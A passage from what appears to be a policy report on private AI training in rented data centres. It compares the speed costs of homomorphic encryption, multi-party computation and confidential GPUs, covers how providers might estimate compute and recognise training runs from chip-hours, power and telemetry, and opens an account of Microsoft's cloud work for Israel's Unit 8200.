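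Fitting a device under a memory module normally requires switching off the server, which destroys the readable copy of the data inside. The provider would then have to wait for the customer to restart the job on that server and release the key again. Exploiting a software flaw like Mior would also require a restart, because the attack takes place while SEV-SNP is starting. A customer that noticed an unexplained interruption might refuse to send the key. After day 90 the customer has no reason to send it, and none of these attacks can decrypt the files the provider still has.

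## What private training costs: the benchmarks

Isolated hardware made training 11 to 24% slower in a 2026 test on a server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Secure multi-party computation makes training thousands of times slower, and homomorphic encryption makes it roughly a million times slower. Isolated hardware is therefore the only practical option for training a large model, though the best tests of it used no more than eight GPUs.

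Many cryptographic benchmarks compare a new encrypted method with an older one, or a GPU with an ordinary processor. Training can become eight times faster in these comparisons and still be too slow to be practical. It is more useful to compare encrypted training with the same training on the same chips without encryption. Where researchers did not measure that, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token gives a rough estimate of the computation needed without encryption.

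### Homomorphic encryption

The largest model in recent tests of encrypted fine-tuning is Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a little over a billion weights. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a single training step took 3,458 seconds on a laptop GPU. The paper uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The provider multiplies encrypted data by the original weights, which it can read, and the customer's computer handles the functions that are poorly suited to encrypted computation. The customer therefore has to stay online throughout training.

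*Felid* describes training that requires no help from the customer, but on a far smaller model, whose two layers hold about 14 million weights in total. One step on 16 texts of 128 tokens took 650.6 seconds on an NVIDIA H200, including 407 seconds for bootstrapping. At this speed, five passes over 3,700 short texts would take nearly nine days. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the better of two versions averaging 0.746 on three language tests, compared with 0.750 for the same adapter trained without encryption. Here too, the provider can read the original weights, so it knows which model the customer started from.

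The researchers also reran the method from *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) on the same GPU. It took 5,238 seconds per step, so *Felid* is eight times faster. They did not time the step without encryption, but it involves only about 1.7 × 10^11 operations. An H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100, would need about half a millisecond at 34% of that speed. *Felid*'s encrypted step is therefore about a million times slower. The measured gap would be smaller, because a large training run can keep a GPU that busy but such a small model can't.

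Models trained from scratch with every weight encrypted are tiny. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network of fewer than 7,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 shrunken images took 2,967 seconds on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. The network classified 90.35% of test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted version. Without encryption, the same training takes about two billion operations, which a laptop could do in about a second.

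GPUs have made encrypted training much faster. In a matched test of 100 updates, Mihara's program took 293 seconds on the GPU and 14,268 on an ordinary processor, and the resulting weights were identical. *FIDESlib* (2025) reports a similar gain for logistic regression on 45,000 loan records with 25 features each. A step with bootstrapping took 169 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 and 16,233 on a processor. The GPU was therefore 96 times faster, but 43 times faster than a version tuned to use 24 processor threads.

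Dedicated chips could speed up encrypted training further. *WHET* (2026) describes a chip design that is 12 to 15 times faster than a homomorphic encryption program on NVIDIA's B200 and performs a bootstrap in under a millisecond. Even if *Felid* ran 15 times faster throughout, it would still be about 80,000 times slower than ordinary training. Chip designers also tend to test these chips on easier tasks than training a deep network. *EFFACT* (2025) includes training a logistic regression, but its deep network benchmark only runs an already trained image classifier, ResNet-20, on a single encrypted image.

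#### Running a finished model

Announcements about neural networks running on encrypted data usually concern inference, which is much easier than training because the provider makes only one pass from input to output. Even inference is slow for larger models. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports a complete run of about 6,600 seconds, during which the data owner had to re-encrypt intermediate values to keep the noise down. A version that didn't need the data owner's help ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The extra keys and larger ciphertexts take up so much memory that a model may not fit on the GPU even if its speed would be acceptable.

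### Multi-party computation

GPUs speed up the arithmetic of multi-party computation but not the messages between the servers. The direct comparison with ordinary GPU training dates from 2021, when *CryptGPU* trained image classifiers on GPUs and found private training roughly 2,000 times slower. *FALCON* (2020), which ran on CPUs, found private training 50 to about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted training on a GPU.

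Recent work has moved on to language models. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) includes a test of fine-tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. The servers had A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and a 3-gigabit network. Training it to tell positive from negative film reviews, with 16 examples of each, took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes of traffic.

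In a separate test with longer texts, a single training step took 652 seconds and transferred 971 gigabytes. That is almost exactly twice what a 3-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in both directions in that time, so the researchers may have counted every byte twice. The forward pass, which is all that inference needs, produced only 27% of the traffic, a share that double counting would not change.

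*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the film-review task to 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per server. The researchers trained only an adapter on the last eight layers, and the data owner ran the first 16 layers unencrypted on its own machine. Each step took 59.6 seconds and 25.9 gigabytes. Accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 86.7% for unencrypted training.

These figures exclude the multiplication triples and other random numbers that a trusted third party supplied in advance, which add 6.8 gigabytes per step. To reduce traffic, the method rounds numbers in a way that occasionally fails badly. The servers detect and discard the affected steps, which made up about a tenth of all steps on film reviews and half on the longer restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The Yelp task took 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes of traffic.

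Servers that belong to separate providers are likely to be in different buildings or cities, with worse connections than this. When Xie and colleagues simulated a slower link (200 megabits per second, with a 40-millisecond round trip), the film-review task took 27.7 hours and the Yelp task more than five days. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports that training a small medical model on three servers took about 1,200 seconds at 5 gigabits per second but 2,700 at 1 gigabit.

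Better protocols have greatly cut the traffic needed for private inference. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) lists methods for running BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million weights, and their traffic ranges from 281 gigabytes in an early study to 0.99 in a later one. A purely homomorphic method needed 0.16 gigabytes, because the customer only sends its encrypted input and receives the result. Training may see similar savings, but Xie and colleagues point out that it can't reuse operations designed for inference without changes. Training produces both much larger and much smaller numbers than inference does, and an error that would spoil one prediction stays in the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, and distorts every later update.

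### Isolated hardware

How much confidential mode slows a single GPU depends mainly on how often data and commands cross the encrypted connection to the host processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed, but each command from the host takes about 12 microseconds longer, and data loads onto the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. The single-GPU tests all concern inference. Performance fell by less than 1% with patched software. With a standard package it fell by 34 to 39%, because confidential mode made the GPU wait for every transfer to finish.

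Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from how heavily each test uses the slow connection to the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, by researchers at the University of Murcia and IBM, found that an H100 handled 45 to 70% more work with confidential mode off. But its test used the connection heavily because it kept swapping models in and out of GPU memory. Training usually leaves the model on the GPU for weeks, so it should slow down much less.

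#### Several GPUs in one server

The training part of the Blackwell test compared protected runs on eight B200s with identical unprotected runs. A step of a 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. With an 8-bit number format, a step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24% longer. Training a 43-billion-weight "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, took 11% longer. According to the test's write-up, encrypted traffic between GPUs caused the whole slowdown.

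In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found far larger slowdowns for data-parallel training, in which every GPU has to share its weight updates with the rest. On four GPUs, an average training step took 8.68 times as long with encryption. A step for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs and 81.8 times as long on eight.

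The GPUs pass their updates around a ring in pieces, and each piece has to be encrypted and checked by the sender and decrypted and checked by the receiver. If a step involves k separate exchanges among n GPUs, the number of these cryptographic operations is

4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per step, so four GPUs require 1,704 operations and eight require 3,976. Training software normally splits the updates into many small exchanges so that it can send them while the GPU is still calculating. Encryption adds a fixed overhead to every exchange, so this splitting slows training down. When Lee and colleagues bundled the updates into nine large transfers instead of 145, the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 to 3.03 times.

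Their results probably overstate the slowdown on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for this kind of training, so they wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. They checked it against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average. But that check used a single GPU, so it didn't test the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown. GPT-2 XL also filled the memory so completely that each GPU processed only one text per step, so each step did very little computation relative to the encryption it required. Blackwell's built-in link encryption is much faster and reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18%.

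The slowdown also depends on how the customer divides the model among GPUs. Lee and colleagues measured a slowdown of just 21% for GPT-2 XL on two GPUs using sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model.

#### Companies' figures and independent ones

According to the Blackwell test, NVIDIA puts the performance loss from confidential inference on Blackwell in the low single digits, and the test itself found a loss of 1 to 3%. The test comes from employees of Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the technology. They published unfavorable results, including the 34 to 39% loss with standard software, but their summary gives the loss for training as 10 to 13%, which omits the 24% loss for the 8-bit format.

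In the independent test, H100s did 45 to 70% more work without protection, which means that protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Confidential.ai measured a similar loss with standard software, although the causes differ. The gap between companies' and academics' results thus seems to come mostly from tuned software and favourable tasks. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so even a careful single percentage may mislead a customer. Of these studies, only Confidential.ai's test measures training on Blackwell, and it is not independent.

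### The measurements together

| Method and source | Model and data | Hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic, Mihara | Under 7,000 weights; 4,800 images, ten passes | One RTX 4090 | Same program on a processor, 100 updates | 2,967 s in all; 49 times faster than the processor |
| Homomorphic, *FIDESlib* | Logistic regression; 45,000 loan records | One RTX 4090 | Processor | 0.169 s per step against 16.2 s |
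| Homomorphic, *Felid* | Adapter on a two-layer language model; 16 texts per step | One H200 | Earlier encrypted method | 651 s per step against 5,238 s |
| Homomorphic with customer's help, *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* | Adapter on Llama-3.2-1B; computer code | One laptop RTX 4060 | None | 3,458 s per step |
| Multi-party, *CryptGPU* | Image classifiers | GPUs | Unencrypted GPU training | About 2,000 times slower |
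| Multi-party, *SecP-Tuning* | All of RoBERTa-large; 32 film reviews | A100 servers, 3 gigabits per second | Its own cheaper method: 8.8 hours, 14.2 TB | 65.9 hours, 67.4 TB |
| Multi-party, Xie and colleagues | Adapter on RoBERTa-large; 32 film reviews | Two A100 servers, 3 gigabits per second | The *SecP-Tuning* results | 2.5 hours, 3.9 TB per server |
| Isolated hardware, Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, data-parallel; short test sentences | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | Same training without encryption | 41.6 times slower; 3.03 after tuning |
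| Isolated hardware, Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, sharded | Two GPUs, emulated encryption | Same training without encryption | 21% slower |
| Isolated hardware, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 41 billion weights; 43 billion in a mixture of experts | Eight B200s | Same server, protection off | 13% slower (24% in 8-bit format); 11% slower |

### What the example run would cost

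The example customer's 1,024 H100s for 90 days come to 92,160 GPU-days. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the unprotected run costs about $4.4 million. The same training would need:

- about 96,800 GPU-days with a 5% slowdown, which adds four and a half days and $220,000;
- about 104,000 with the 13% measured on Blackwell, which adds 12 days and $575,000;
- about 279,000 with the threefold slowdown that remained after tuning on four GPUs, so the run would take nine months;
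- about 92 million with a thousandfold slowdown, which means 246 years on the same chips, or $4.4 billion.

The 13% figure is optimistic for this customer because H100s lack Blackwell's link encryption and traffic between the 128 servers must pass through the host processors. Lee and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of 4 gigabytes per second for encryption on the host.

If the customer trains a 70-billion-weight model, keeps one copy on each server and processes 4 million tokens per step, the arithmetic for each step takes about five seconds. Each GPU also has to send about 35 gigabytes of updates and new weights to other servers, which takes nearly nine seconds if every GPU gets the full 4 gigabytes per second. Even if computation and communication overlap perfectly, the run would take about 80% longer, or 161 days. Traffic inside each server would add to this, while larger batches would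 reduce it. The run would be expensive but feasible, and a customer with Blackwell chips should do better.

Multi-party computation would be infeasible. In tests by Xie and colleagues, just eight layers of a small model generated 43 to 48 megabytes of traffic per token. At that rate, the 6.4 trillion tokens in the example would produce nearly 300 exabytes. Sending that in 90 days would take a connection of about 300 terabits per second, and a larger model would need far more. The thousandfold slowdown is also optimistic. By the same rough method as for *Felid*, the steps in these tests were 15,000 to 20,000 times slower than on an A100 at 34% of full speed.

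If a provider uses billed chip-hours to estimate the size of a training run on isolated hardware, these overheads would make the estimate somewhat too high. Protection can also push a customer over the limit of 758 H100s in the November 2026 export rule. A Chinese company that needs 700 H100s for an unprotected run would need 791 to finish in the same time if protection slowed training by 13%.

With homomorphic encryption, the same estimate would be wrong by a factor of about a million. The example customer's 92,160 GPU-days would provide only about 2 × 10^18 useful operations, enough to train a 100-million-weight model on about 3.5 billion tokens. A provider that recognises homomorphic encryption can therefore rule out that the customer is training a large model from scratch. Fine-tuning is harder to rule out. The same number of operations would be enough to fine-tune a public 70-billion-weight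 model on about 5 million tokens, if homomorphic encryption worked at that size, and a specialised dataset may well be smaller.

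## What can be inferred without reading the data

A provider that cannot read a customer's files can still estimate how much computing a run used, usually to within a factor of two or three. It can probably also tell that the customer is training a model. In tests on up to eight GPUs, researchers have separated training from other work with 97 to 98% accuracy. But most of the tests relied on readings that a provider may lose when the customer turns on confidential mode, and the researchers did not try to identify a model's purpose in any of them.

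### The signals a provider already has

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can establish two facts about a run from information they largely hold already: its workload type and the amount of computing it consumed. Very few customers rent thousands of linked AI chips, so a provider can ignore nearly all of its business and look closely at a handful of accounts. For those, it has several signals:

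- **Chip count and type.** Tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network make large-scale training much more likely.
- **Duration.** The length of the rental caps the total amount of arithmetic.
- **Network layout and traffic.** Servers that train a model together exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet during the run. Servers that answer users' questions are in contact with the internet all the time.
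- **Power draw.** A busy chip uses far more power than an idle one, and the pattern over time may differ between training and inference.
- **Utilisation.** This is the share of a chip's capacity in use, which tends to be steady in training and variable in inference.

In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six commercial providers, large and small, said they often already collect such readings to understand customers' workloads and tune their services. Customers can hardly falsify the chip count or the duration, and these two figures are enough to roughly estimate the total computation.

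### From chip-hours to FLOP

The estimate is a multiplication:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its own records, and it can look up the peak speed. Utilisation in this formula means the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average, and the provider has to guess it. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the example customer's run comes to:

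1,024 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Earlier sections used 34%, which gives 2.7 × 10^24. Neither percentage was measured on this customer's run. The number format also matters, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a provider that can't read the code may not know which the customer chose.

| Utilisation | Total in 16-bit format | Total in 8-bit format |
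|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The plausible totals thus differ by a factor of three within one format and by a factor of six across both. This doesn't matter for some legal thresholds, because the customer can't reach 10^26 FLOP with these chips in 90 days. California's SB 53 and Biden's revoked order both use that figure. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the export framework of January 2025, since rescinded, also used it to decide which model weights to control.

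The EU's threshold of 10^25 is closer. The run could reach it only in the 8-bit format, at about 63% utilisation, which is high but possible. The provider could say that the customer is very probably below the threshold, but could not prove this from invoices alone.

The guess matters most for somewhat larger customers. To reach 10^25 operations in 90 days in the 16-bit format, a customer needs about 2,200 H100s at 60% utilisation or 6,500 at 20%. If a customer has a number of chips in that range, the provider cannot tell from chip-hours whether the run reaches 10^25. Published worked examples also need checking. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 in 90 days at 34% utilisation takes around 60,000 H100s, but at 989 trillion operations a second per chip, that many would reach 1.6 × 10^26, and 38,000 would be enough.

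Confidential mode makes the guess harder. If protection made the example run take 80% longer, as estimated earlier for H100s in many servers, utilisation would fall from 40% to about 22%, and the customer would get only 1.75 × 10^24 useful operations in its 90 days. A provider that assumed 40% would overestimate the number of useful operations by 80%.

The result is also a total for everything the customer did with the chips. The customer may have trained one large model or ten small ones, or used some of the computation to answer users' questions. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the total as an upper limit on any single training run. A total below a threshold shows that the customer did not cross it, but if the total is above the threshold, the provider also needs to know that all the computation went into one model before concluding that the customer crossed it.

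Even an exact compute figure would only be a starting point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because outsiders can verify it early. But it also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as an initial filter.

### How much a power meter adds

A power meter might seem to remove the guesswork, since every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far this goes. Their model of a chip's power at any moment is:

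power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where in memory those values sit, and the voltage. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore produce the same reading as many that each use little. The energy used by overhead, such as fans and idle circuits, also varies.

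Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a ratio, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the power record can't rule out, divided by what the machine could do at full speed in the number format the customer declared. They measured the energy ranges on NVIDIA's A100 and got a β of 1.16 in the worst case. A power meter alone then couldn't rule out undeclared computing equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because the undeclared computing might use a faster format.

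That worst case assumes that every unknown takes its least favourable value at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. But the researchers also constructed a workload that matched the expected energy and still left at least 0.41 unaccounted for. They reduced β to 0.059 only by giving the inspector more ways to check, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions and comparing the two runs. A provider can't do that with an encrypted run, because it has neither the code nor the data.

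If the ratios for the A100 also held for the H100, a β of 0.059 would leave about 4.6 × 10^23 operations unaccounted for in the example run, and a β of 1.16 would leave about 9.1 × 10^24, more than the run itself. These figures describe what an inspector could prove against an operator it distrusts. A meter is still useful with an ordinary customer. If it shows, for example, that half the chips stood idle for a month, the provider can lower its estimate.

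### When several providers share a run

A provider can count only the chips it rents out. If the example customer rented 512 H100s from each of two companies, each company would calculate about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither could tell from its own records whether that was the whole training run. The TPP test in the November 2026 export rule also depends on what each data centre's operator can count.

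Customers have ordinary reasons to train in more than one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and projects that it will reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Permits and grid connections for a single site of that size are hard to get. A company may also pre-train with one provider and fine-tune with another that is cheaper or closer to its users. The second provider then sees only a tiny amount of computation, even though the model may be very large.

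Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy to add up the computing used in a training run across one provider's data centres, but hard to do so across companies. They expect a well-chosen threshold to help. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, and each new generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. That holds for a run of 10^27 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 could be split between just two providers, at 6 × 10^25 each. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so that threshold is no longer above the largest models.

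As a remedy, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers report every sizeable job to a central body under a coded customer identity. The body would then add up the compute used by jobs that follow one another, and by jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. Because the parts of a run may be small, providers would have to report jobs far below the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the paper suggests a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

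The scheme also sets a speed limit, low enough that training a 10^26 FLOP model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. The limit is roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, and the example customer's cluster has a peak of 1.0 × 10^18. The scheme would therefore already list this customer as a possible trainer of frontier models, although its likely total compute is about a thirtieth of the legal threshold. That total alone would be enough to list it, and a weather institute with the same hardware would be listed too. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because so few customers rent on this scale.

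This argument is not based on an experiment. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that each knows who its customers really are, and that all share their records. The last assumption is the weakest because the providers answer to different governments. Training methods that need less traffic between sites would also make it harder to recognise two jobs as parts of one run.

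### Telling training from other work

The best-known public data for recognising workloads is *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), a set of monitoring logs from a research cluster at MIT. The logs cover processor and GPU use, memory, the file system and physical readings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited other researchers to identify jobs from this data. Its labelled part holds 3,430 jobs, which the organisers created by running ten common neural networks for images, language and graphs (data about connections, such as social networks) and labelled by hand.

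Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data could identify with 95% accuracy which of the ten networks was running, but they list several reasons why a commercial provider should expect worse. The organisers ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. A 5% error rate may also be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The cluster is also old and small by current standards. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) describes 224 servers with two V100 GPUs each, and the V100 is two generations older than the H100.

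Two studies from 2026 test, on current chips, whether it is possible to tell that a GPU is training a model at all. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides once a second: GPU use, memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host processor. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using at most eight GPUs at a time. The runs included training models of up to 70 billion weights, answering questions with language models, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

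Their classifier, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second stretches of data. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. It did almost as well on five-second stretches, and it was at least 99% accurate on a GPU model it had not seen before. When the researchers held out one ordinary workload at a time and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Customers may disguise their workloads, which makes these classifiers less accurate but usually slows the training.

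Because most rentals are not training runs, a classifier with a 3% false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a provider applied it to 10,000 rentals, of which 100 were training. It would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 303 others, so three out of four flagged customers would be doing something else. Watching each customer for weeks would remove the random errors, but not those from a workload that always resembles training. Looking only at very large rentals, as Heim and colleagues recommend, would help more, because a much larger share of those customers are training.

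Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only the current in one H200's power cable, using a probe clamped around the cable outside the computer. They sampled the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings. The 930 recordings cover 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three types of training, plus 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

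The method works because power dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the GPU updates the weights and mostly waits for its memory. Inference has no such update. Most of the useful signal is below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. That still left about 39,000 readings a second, so a provider that logs power once a second would need new equipment to capture the same detail.

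These experiments were all much smaller than the example run. Training on a thousand GPUs may well be easier to recognise than training on one, since the GPUs have to exchange updates on a common schedule, and Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs easier to detect than training on one. But fine-tuning a small model on a single server produces less evidence, and Heim and colleagues call classification likely feasible only for large-scale pre-training and inference. Ansari adds that the distinction between training and inference may fade as the two become more alike. Reinforcement learning, for instance, has the model write many answers and then trains it on the good ones, so the same chips do both.

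### What confidential mode takes away

The researchers do not report running these tests with confidential mode on. Whether the results would hold in that mode depends on where each reading comes from.

In confidential mode, providers most clearly lose access to detailed performance counters, which record activity inside the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the mode disables profiling with these counters by design, along with the chip's fine-grained timers, so that they can't leak protected data. Some counters tally operations by number format, which would settle the 8-bit question above. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that used 24 such counters to tell families of inference workloads apart with 87 to 93% accuracy, though it made the workloads run 13 to 54 times slower.

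The provider also loses its direct view of the GPU from the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the roughly four million register fields an H100 exposes to the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of them returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and only 1,042 returned any other value. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those fields mean, so a few may still be informative.

NVIDIA's driver supplies the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's sealed virtual machine, so the provider would probably need the customer to pass the readings on. The provider could replace some of them with its own measurements. It can measure power and temperature from outside, and the researchers checked a desktop GPU's power readings against an ordinary smart plug. Encrypted traffic to the GPU passes through memory outside the sealed area, where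 the provider may be able to gauge its volume. But the 98.2% accuracy came from all nine readings together.

A probe on the power cable should still work when training is encrypted, because the chips still draw current. But encryption may change the pattern of power use over time, so a classifier trained on unprotected runs could make more mistakes. To address this, the provider can run its own training jobs in confidential mode and use them as labelled examples. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers build such a collection for each type of cluster they rent out.

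*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another way to detect GPU use when neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted, by measuring how long calculations and memory accesses take. But these measurements appear to need a program on the GPU, and a provider can't add one to a sealed machine unless the customer agrees.

| Test | Readings | What it told apart | Accuracy | Hardware | Does the provider keep the readings in confidential mode? |
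|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud data, as reported by Heim and colleagues | Processor and GPU use, memory, temperature | Ten neural networks | 95% | Research cluster with V100s | Mostly not |
| WAVE, as reported by Rahman and Tajdari | 24 performance counters | Families of inference workloads | 87–93% | NVIDIA GPUs | No |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from NVIDIA's software | Training and everything else | 98.2% | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs | Some, by measuring from outside |
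| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | Training, inference and other work | 97% | One H200 | Probably |

Network traffic between servers may be the provider's best remaining signal, but it is missing from the table because none of these tests used it. Confidential mode encrypts what the servers send but leaves the volume and timing visible. Seferis and Fist note that servers training copies of the same model exchange an amount of data comparable to the model's size after each batch. In the example, each server would send about 280 gigabytes per step. If the provider assumed four bytes per weight, two for the update and two for the new value, it would conclude that the model has about 70 billion weights. With the earlier estimate of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and six operations per weight for each token, it could then estimate that the customer is training on around 7.5 trillion tokens.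 The provider could make both estimates without decrypting anything, but they would be wrong if the customer had arranged the training differently.

### Recommender or language model, civilian or military

The November 2026 rule has an exception for recommender systems, so it is important to tell a recommender from a language model. None of the experiments above distinguishes the two. The MIT data comes closest because it separates neural networks by type, but its categories are image, language and graph networks, with none for recommenders.

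In some cases, a provider may be able to tell whether a customer is training a recommender or a language model without reading the data. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier work in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables revealed the layout of a neural network, so a model's architecture can leave traces outside the chip. Many recommenders keep enormous tables with an entry for every user and product, and look up only a few entries for each example. That should produce different memory and network traffic from a language model, which uses most or all of its weights for every token. But other recommenders have the same architecture as language models, and their traces would be much the same.

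Scale could still give the provider a reason to ask about a customer's stated purpose. If a shopping company says it is training a recommender, and the traffic suggests a model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens, the provider might reasonably want an explanation. The company might have a good one, since a large retailer can have trillions of recorded clicks.

None of the experiments compares a civilian model with a military one, and it is hard to see how the signals could tell them apart. Suppose two customers each fine-tune the same public image model on 10,000 labelled photographs, one of diseased crops and the other of armoured vehicles. If the photographs are the same size and the settings match, the two runs will use the same number of chip-hours and send the same amount of data with the same timing. The power records would differ slightly, because the energy per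 operation depends a little on the values being multiplied, but none of these studies tries to infer what a picture shows from such differences. A provider worried about the 2025 policy on military models would learn more by finding out who the customers are and who owns them.

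## What providers have known in practice

In the best-documented disputes over what customers did with rented computers, nobody has reported that encryption stopped the provider from learning what the customer was doing. Microsoft had promised not to open its customer's files. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out NVIDIA chips, was dealing with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and US rules largely allowed such rentals at the time. Neither case is a clean test of encrypted training, because the Microsoft case mainly concerns stored recordings and nobody has published what the chips in the Megaspeed case were computing.

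### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. +972 Magazine, one of the Guardian's partners, published its own version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so Unit 8200's share of the data is unknown.

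Microsoft knew a good deal about this customer. According to +972 Magazine, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Engineers from both sides then worked together daily. The unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. The leaked documents apparently do not state the project's purpose. But an intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. The source added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Since the unit is an eavesdropping agency, the files were probably intercepted communications.

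Microsoft disputes this. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company's work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

#### Two reviews of the same customer

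In May 2025, three months before the Guardian's article, Microsoft (2025) published a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Arab News, relaying the Guardian's reporting, says this conclusion relied on assurances from staff in Israel that senior executives in the United States later doubted. The Guardian identified several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 and had served in it or were still reservists.

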